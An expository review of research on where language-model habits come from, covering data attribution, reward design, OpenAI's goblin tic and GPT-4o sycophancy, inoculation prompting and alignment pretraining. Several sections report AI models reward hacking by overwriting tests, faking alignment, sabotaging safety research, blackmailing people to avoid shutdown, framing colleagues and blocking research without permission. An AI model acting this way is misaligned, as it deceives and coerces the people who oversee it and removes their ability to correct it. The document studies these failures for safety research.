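Rosser and Lee used a better test: training only on examples that should have nothing to do with the habit. They took a version of OLMo 3 that had not yet been trained as an assistant, fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling people that their feelings are valid. Every habit except refusing harmful requests also appeared when they trained only on programming problems, though some were weaker.

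Refusal was the only habit that tracing helped to remove. For the others, deleting the top-ranked 10% of examples generally worked no better than deleting a random 10%, regardless of the ranking method. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but deleting 10% of the examples did not reduce the model's use of such phrases. Removing bold formatting from the training answers did not reduce the share of replies that used bold.

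Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned these habits in midtraining, as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data can bring that character out. This would be a harmless version of what happens when fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code brings out a villainous character. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had skipped midtraining, which supports this explanation. The training runs were short and changed only a small set of added weights, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning. If it does, looking for the source of most of these habits in the fine-tuning data would mean searching the wrong stage of training.

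In most demonstrations of tracing, researchers avoid the problem by planting the fault themselves. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) deliberately concentrated a planted behaviour in a few training episodes, because an attribution method can be tested only where there is a cause to find. Success rates from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how well tracing works on faults that nobody planted.

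### Traits that nobody can read in the data

Subliminal learning is the extreme case of a bias whose source cannot be found by inspecting the training examples. The earlier example used paraphrased text, but the standard experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, needs only numbers. A model told to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982", and a second model is fine-tuned on the results. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes replies with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models.

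A judge reading those numbers would find nothing to delete. An attribution method might score some sequences higher than others, but if nearly all of them carry a little of the trait, deleting the few thousand with the highest scores would still leave many that carry it, as happened with OLMo 3's sycophancy.

If the developer has a record of which model wrote the data, they could test that model for the trait directly, as Blank and colleagues did with their teacher models, and have a different model write the examples again. The model's name alone may not be enough, though. In the cat experiment, the trait came from an instruction, and the same model would pass the test without it. The record therefore has to include the prompts the model received when it wrote the data.

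## Does it help to know which reward produced a habit?

Habits learned during reinforcement learning often come from a scoring rule. There is no fixed set of examples to search, because the model writes its own training answers and changes as training goes on. If a developer deleted the answers that taught a bad habit and trained again, the habit would probably return, because the model would write similar answers and the reward would score them just as highly.

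### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If a group of answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ earns rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of answer *i* is:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then moves the weights in the direction Σ *A*ᵢ ∇log *p*(*y*ᵢ), which makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

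Suppose four answers are equally good, but one contains the word "goblin" and scores 0.1 higher. Its advantage is 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. A bonus of 0.001 or 10 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. A reward that scores "goblin" even slightly higher can therefore teach the model to use the word when the answers would otherwise score the same.

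An answer's effect on the model also depends on the rest of its group. If all four answers in a group mention goblins and score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A developer can't tell what an answer taught the model from its text alone, so a useful record would also need the scores and the other answers in the group.

### Searching for the answers that earned a bonus

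Nautiyal built the BehaviorTrace tests to check whether attribution methods still work under these conditions. He first used ten supervised examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT", then trained the model for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 of those steps, a random half of the answers could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT.

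The bonus did cause the habit. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, leaving out the answers that had earned the bonus reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points across three runs, while leaving out the same number of random answers had no effect.

The attribution methods identified the steps at which the model learned something, but not which answers had taught it to write QZXBT. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well and matched or beat the best method in two of the three runs. The bonus had created differences in reward within groups, and GRPO changes the model only where such differences exist. When Nautiyal compared only answers from the steps at which the model learned something, every method fell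 to roughly chance level, because each step had one gradient for all its answers.

Calculating a separate gradient for each answer helped little. By then, 82–93% of the model's answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual. Each answer's probability under the model identified the ones with QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method did. After a correction for probability, the direction of the gradient separated the two kinds of answer in two runs out of three. In one of those two, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 (0.5 is chance) on a fresh sample of answers from the same trained model.

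In all three runs, the gradient of the word QZXBT alone, taken where it occurred in real answers, pointed towards the behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that scores for single words work better than scores for whole documents. The method has limited practical use here, since a word search would find QZXBT with much less work. Nobody knows yet whether it would work for a habit like sycophancy, which is spread over a whole answer. The model was also small, and Nautiyal tested only one planted habit.

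### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search that succeeded by comparing scores instead of gradients. The first clue came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming.

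The second clue came with GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. If the habit had come from a general fashion for the word on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities. But the Nerdy personality also came with written instructions to use language playfully, and those instructions could have produced the pattern even if training played no part.

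The third clue pointed to training. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show what the reward was responding to, because answers with goblins in them may be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing the creature in each answer with something duller and rescoring the answer would show how much the word itself mattered.

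The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet other users saw goblins too. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Reusing the model's answers probably spread the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the answers that score well mention goblins.
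2. The model mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Training on those examples makes the word more likely still.

When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

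OpenAI made four corrections, which required different kinds of knowledge:

| Correction | What OpenAI had to know | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Where the habit was concentrated | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Remove the reward | Which reward favoured the words | None |
| Filter creature words out of training data | The words | None |
| Tell GPT-5.5 not to mention the creatures | The words | None |

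The last correction, an instruction to the model, was a stopgap, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which banned the whole list of creatures unless one was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The ban became public when OpenAI posted Codex's instructions online, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published its explanation later that week.

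GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the personality reduced the habit in one model but did not prevent it in the next. The reward had already shaped the model, and the reused answers could pass the habit on to later models. There appear to be no published figures on whether models trained after OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data still have the habit.

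### A reward that outweighed another

A habit can also come from the balance between rewards, even if none of them has changed. Suppose training combines a main reward with one based on user feedback. In this invented example, the main reward prefers an honest answer and users prefer a flattering one:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 |
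| Total with weights of 80% and 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total with weights of 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Shifting a fifth of the weight from the main reward to user feedback is enough to make flattery the winning strategy.

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

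OpenAI corrected the model before working out the cause. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback required a saved copy of the earlier model, but OpenAI didn't need to know which reward was responsible. But a rollback also discards whatever the update had improved.

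Knowing the cause mattered more for later updates, since combining the same rewards in the same way could bring the sycophancy back. OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily. But most of the changes it announced concerned testing. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and a trial group of users had liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since promised to add one, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. A test for sycophancy can catch the habit even when it has a cause that a better feedback reward wouldn't remove.

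### What the company accounts leave untested

The goblin account includes a plausible cause and a later decline, but the two are only loosely connected. Mentions of goblins fell in March, when OpenAI withdrew a personality whose written instructions encouraged playful language. They might have fallen just as much if the reward had played no part in the habit. In the GPT-4o case, the rollback reversed every change in the update, so we can't tell from its success whether the thumbs-up reward in particular caused the problem.

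To test the goblin explanation, OpenAI could train four models from the same starting point. One would lose the reward, one would have creature words filtered out of its reused data, and one would get both changes. The fourth would get neither, but would then go through generic fine-tuning on answers with ordinary metaphors. If filtering worked as well as removing the reward, knowing which words to filter would have been enough. Filtering seems unlikely to keep working, since the reward would encourage new goblins in every round of reinforcement learning, but this comparison would show how much finding the reward helped. For GPT-4o, the equivalent test would repeat the April update without the thumbs-up reward.

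Researchers can run this kind of experiment on smaller models by choosing a reward with a known flaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, for example, compares three kinds of correction in Qwen3-4B in two such settings. In the first, the model can overwrite the tests that check its code. In the second, a medical conversation, the model earns part of its reward for sycophancy.

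### When cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

A model that overwrites its tests is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack on the company's real coding tasks could make a model broadly misaligned. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the resulting models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

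Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the models behave better in chat but helped less in agentic tasks, where the model acts on its own. Dubiński and colleagues cite this result as an early case of misalignment that depends on context, like the misbehaviour they found after realigning GPT-4o with good conversations.

Three other measures worked. One was preventing the hacking, and another was making the safety training more varied, which can be done without knowing where the habit came from. The third, and the most reliable according to Jose and Stastny, was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed and leave this instruction out when people use the model.

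Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected results into its code. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

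| Training | Does the model learn to hack? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 in individual runs |
| Flawed tests, with permission to hack | Yes | About the same as in models that never hacked |
| Repaired tests | No | Low |
| Documents approving of hacking, then flawed tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs |

The permission read "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". It kept the model's cheating from spreading into blackmail and similar conduct, though the model still cheated. Repairing the tests removed both problems, so a developer who knows exactly which tests are flawed and can fix them has little reason to use inoculation. But inoculation can help when some flaws remain.

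The last row of the table describes an attempt to counter an earlier influence, the pretraining text. Reward hacking presumably leads to other misconduct because that text associates the two, so Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

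The same technique worked when there was no existing association to overcome. The researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on them and then taught to hack gave more answers that judged actions this way. But the technique did not break the old association, at least with 200 million tokens of training, so having a good idea of why the misconduct spreads did not give the researchers a way to remove the cause.

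In another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found less misalignment to correct. They trained open models with 7 to 120 billion weights, which consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. When the prompt described the hacks, the overall misalignment rate in the most misaligned runs was only 4.0–6.4%.

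Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions on the 7-billion-weight model. On two of their tests, they saw the most misalignment with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence that inoculation fails, because they trained only one model per version and used a setting they later suspected of reducing misalignment. But it does show that the benefit found at Anthropic may not carry over to every model and training method.

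### Why permission can prevent a habit

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. As explained earlier, a word's gradient shrinks with 1 − *p* as the model's probability *p* for that word rises. If an instruction to cheat raises *p* from 5% to 90%, this factor falls from 0.95 to 0.1. Because the instruction already makes the cheating likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

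In one experiment, GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits when trained on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

They also trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code described earlier. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, a narrower prompt about writing code with subtle errors also reduced the misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

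Another experiment tested more directly whether an inoculation prompt has to make the model expect the behaviour. The researchers taught a model an invented fact, such as that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on this fact worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it, which supports the explanation.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In four of five cases, the more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better the prompt tended to prevent the model from learning that behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one experiment, they trained a small model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by copying its expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems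 properly after training than before.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In two of their settings, the protection also seemed to weaken with longer training.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites other work in which the technique gave only partial protection against reward hacking. It also cites evidence that part of the benefit comes from training with a fixed prompt and then removing it, whatever the prompt says. Anthropic has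 still used inoculation when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Removing the prompt may also leave some of the misbehaviour in place. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could become misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation, even if the prompt had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the model had written its own training answers, as it does in reinforcement learning.

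Inoculation requires a developer to know which behaviour the training might reward, but not which answers or which part of the reward would teach it. Familiar problems such as cheating on tests may be easy to anticipate. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating data without the bad behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore use the prompt without being sure that the reward was flawed. The method would have helped much less with the goblins, because nobody at OpenAI had a reason to mention them in a training prompt until the habit had appeared.

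## Should a disposition from pretraining be removed at its source or trained against later?

A developer who finds a fault in the fine-tuning data or the rewards can fix it and repeat only the last stages of training. A fault in the pretraining data is much harder to fix, because it means changing a corpus of billions of documents and retraining the model from scratch. Before doing that, the developer needs good evidence that the disposition comes from pretraining, and some reason to think that changing the corpus would work better than further training.

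### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Gadhia and colleagues measured occupational gender bias after each stage of Olmo 3's training, which shows when the bias appeared. The bias may still have come from an earlier stage, since fine-tuning could bring out a tendency that the pretrained model had but did not show.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for hidden tendencies of this kind by swapping fine-tuning data between models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same. For each bias, they asked questions with and without the misleading element and scored the difference between the answers from −1 to 1.

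The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two datasets that the models' developers had used for fine-tuning. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar bias scores if the biases came from that data, while models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

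The pretrained model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. Across all the scores, models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. The gap was 4% for fine-tuning data and 1% for random groupings. Even 12% is modest, so much of the variation between models did not come from the pretrained model.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, shows how pretraining and fine-tuning can interact. On one test, the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to 0. Fine-tuning by their developers moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still scored below 0 and most versions of T5 above it. The direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, even though testing that model before fine-tuning would have shown almost no bias.

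T5 and OLMo also differ in size and design, so a bias that follows the pretrained model doesn't necessarily come from the pretraining text. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are more alike. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that corrections during pretraining may work better than later ones, but they tested no corrections.

### A bias with two sources

An older experiment gave almost the opposite result. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to the classifiers that developers build from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

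"Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need" (Steed et al., 2022) used a form of projection, the standard correction for word embeddings, to reduce the stereotypes in RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to identify people's occupations from their biographies. This worked on the pretrained model but barely changed the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The fine-tuning data predicted the classifier's bias much better than the pretrained model's stereotypes did.

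Correcting the fine-tuning data didn't work either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. In the toxicity task, the classifier treated some words for groups of people, such as "gay", as signs of toxicity. The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across these words matched the original after each change, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

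| | Words left in the fine-tuning data | Words removed from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers both skipped pretraining and removed the words. This is the same problem as the two 10s in the earlier worked example, with training stages instead of documents. If a model learns the same stereotype in both stages, removing either source has a small effect, and a developer who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters much.

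Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model's weights, not its pretraining text, so they did not test a correction at the source. RoBERTa is also small, and a classifier learns its entire task in fine-tuning. The experiment is now mainly useful as a reason not to assume that a bias has only one source.

### Political leanings

The same difficulty affects current work on political opinions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all the data they sampled, by a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining and midtraining data, 4.5 in Olmo 3's preference data and 6.3 in its supervised fine-tuning data. Political text was about twice as common in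 pretraining as in post-training, but less one-sided.

The team then compared the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, grouped into eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88.

That correlation rests on only eight issues, and the stances in the different pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. Olmo 3's post-training data also lean the same way as its pretraining data, so the correlation cannot show which stage is responsible. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim and leave testing the effects of changing the data to future work. They use the word "stances" instead of "biases" because a consistent opinion is not necessarily something to correct.

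In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, on one of three kinds of Chinese document: news articles that the government had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then went through standard post-training in English.

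After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and described a "people's democracy". So a fairly small amount of pretraining text can create a disposition that ordinary post-training does not remove.

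Deleting such text from a real corpus would be difficult. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large open web corpus and found that 1.64% of the documents, over 3.1 million, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the copies in place, and a search for matching passages would miss articles that repeat the same message in different words.

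### Four versions of the pretraining data

Text about AI is another plausible source of bad behaviour. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict this text might learn to associate AI assistants with such behaviour, and then behave that way itself when told it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

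In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. The first model's data were unfiltered. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, around 9% of the corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth models used the unfiltered data plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing a harmful action in the third model's data and a good one in the fourth's.

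The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action half the time.

The researchers based the artificial documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. They held back the other 1,503 questions, which drew on different sources, to see whether the effects would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

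| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model shows the effect of removing a whole topic from the training data. Its lower rates of misaligned choices suggest that text about AI was one source of them. But more than half of those choices remained on both sets of questions, and adding good examples reduced them far more without deleting anything. Combining the filter with the good examples gave about the same result as the good examples alone.

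Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had very few examples of AIs in high-stakes situations to learn from. The good documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and explained its reasons for rejecting it.

The comparison gives adding documents an advantage over deleting them, because the good documents addressed the test questions directly, while the blocklist was a crude filter that removed useful text about AI along with the bad. A filter aimed as closely at the test might have done better. Results on the held-out questions partly address this objection, though Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

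### What post-training changed

All four models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. This ordinary safety training did not make up for the difference in pretraining. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples.

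The model with added bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. This may be because a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly is easier to train out of it. If so, deleting every description of misconduct could make later correction harder. But some models that received the bad examples later in pretraining stayed more misaligned after post-training.

These results are limited evidence about early versus late correction because the safety material in pretraining was better targeted than the material in post-training. The good documents used in pretraining dealt with deception, power-seeking and similar risks, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests from users. To compare the stages fairly, the team could have turned the good documents into conversations and added them to the unfiltered model's fine-tuning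 data.

The team also tested adding the good documents after the original pretraining. They took a model that had finished pretraining and midtraining on unfiltered data, then trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from the good documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many good documents throughout pretraining. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit after the model has learned from all the bad text. This saves a lot of computing, because each full training run took about 20,000 hours of high-end GPU time.

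The models trained with good examples scored lower on general ability. Their average across seven tests was 45% with good examples throughout and 47% with good examples at the end, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model and 48% for the filtered one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of these differences may be chance. The good examples kept their effect after further training on harmless data, but they did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

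### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic corrected a related fault in its commercial models. In one test, an AI agent at a fictional organisation learns from emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic considered three explanations:

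1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other parts of post-training, such as training for general ability.
3. The safety training had a gap, so in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic now thinks the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of the safety training used chat conversations, which can leave behaviour in agentic tasks largely unchanged. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to that name. Anthropic suspects the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction would.

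Kutasov and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour fell during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that post-training rewards had caused it. But the runs they describe used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so a decline was expected and is little evidence about whether training for general ability had encouraged blackmail.

All of this evidence is indirect. Anthropic did not trace the blackmail to particular stories or pretrain a model without them. The effect of changing the name shows that safety training had not reached every character the model could play, but it does not show where those characters learned to blackmail. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is better evidence that text about AI contributes to such choices, though it was much smaller than Claude and only answered multiple-choice questions.

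### Refusals, reasons and advice

Anthropic first tried the obvious correction, which doesn't require knowing where the behaviour came from. It generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave. It then tried variations on this method. The table shows the rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

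| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in near-identical scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Anthropic got answers with reasons by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. The model behaved well in both versions of the data, but in the new version it explained which values were at stake, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave.

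The advice data were less like the tests. In them, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight asked Claude what to do. Claude faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools. Training on this dataset still worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios nearly identical to the tests, and the resulting model behaved better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-identical scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training.

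In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on advice about the same topic left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no correction. Most of the improvement came from the careful answers, and writing them required a clear idea of good behaviour but no knowledge of where the bad behaviour came from.

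### Better stories

The remaining correction followed from the suspected source. If Claude had learned from fiction how an AI behaves under threat, different fiction might change what it had learned. Anthropic had a language model write stories about AI systems that act in line with the constitution, then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories before a short round of ordinary chat training. Misaligned behaviour fell significantly.

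Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures can't be compared with the 22% and 3% above, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from models with much less post-training. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which reduced misalignment further.

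This is the clearest case in which a theory about where a bias came from suggested a correction that worked, but it is weaker evidence that the theory is true. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature of the stories matters. Some show characters with good "mental health", who for example set boundaries or handle criticism calmly, but the researchers think any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. They do not report a comparison with stories about kind and ethical humans. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from good examples in general, and the science fiction might have mattered little.

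### How much did the diagnosis contribute?

Anthropic's corrections drew on different kinds of knowledge:

| Correction | What suggested it |
|---|---|
| Near-identical scenarios | The failed tests |
| Answers with reasons | Trial and error with the data |
| Ethical advice | The wish for training data unlike the tests |
| Safety training with tools | The gap in the safety training |
| Documents and stories | The suspected source in pretraining, and the success of the advice data |

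A team with no theory about pretraining could have found the first three corrections, including the one that needed the least data. But Anthropic might not have looked for broader remedies if it had seen the blackmail as an isolated fault.

To address the gap in its safety training, Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to its existing safety exercises, even though the model never needed the tools. Misaligned behaviour then fell somewhat faster during training. Anthropic needed only a record of what its safety data contained to notice the gap, and attribution could not have scored the missing examples.

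Anthropic's broader training left some related behaviour uncorrected. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note Anthropic's reported progress on blackmail but describe new failures in models from several companies. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a research project that it has objected to on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13, though both told the team what they had done. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so these rates do not reflect ordinary use.

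### Adding good data or deleting bad data

The experiments with AI text favour adding text over deleting it. To delete a diffuse source, a developer has to find nearly all of it, and the model may still learn the same thing from whatever remains or from a later stage, as RoBERTa did. Deletion also leaves the model without an example of what to do instead. Added text can supply that example, and the developer can add it near the end of pretraining without first finding the documents responsible.

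Bad text can also help a model recognise harm. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on toxic posts, but not to imitate them, became better at recognising toxicity. An assistant trained without any text about deception or abuse of power may be worse at noticing when a user's plan involves either. Tice and colleagues still see a place for filtering out information that is itself a problem, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is watching.

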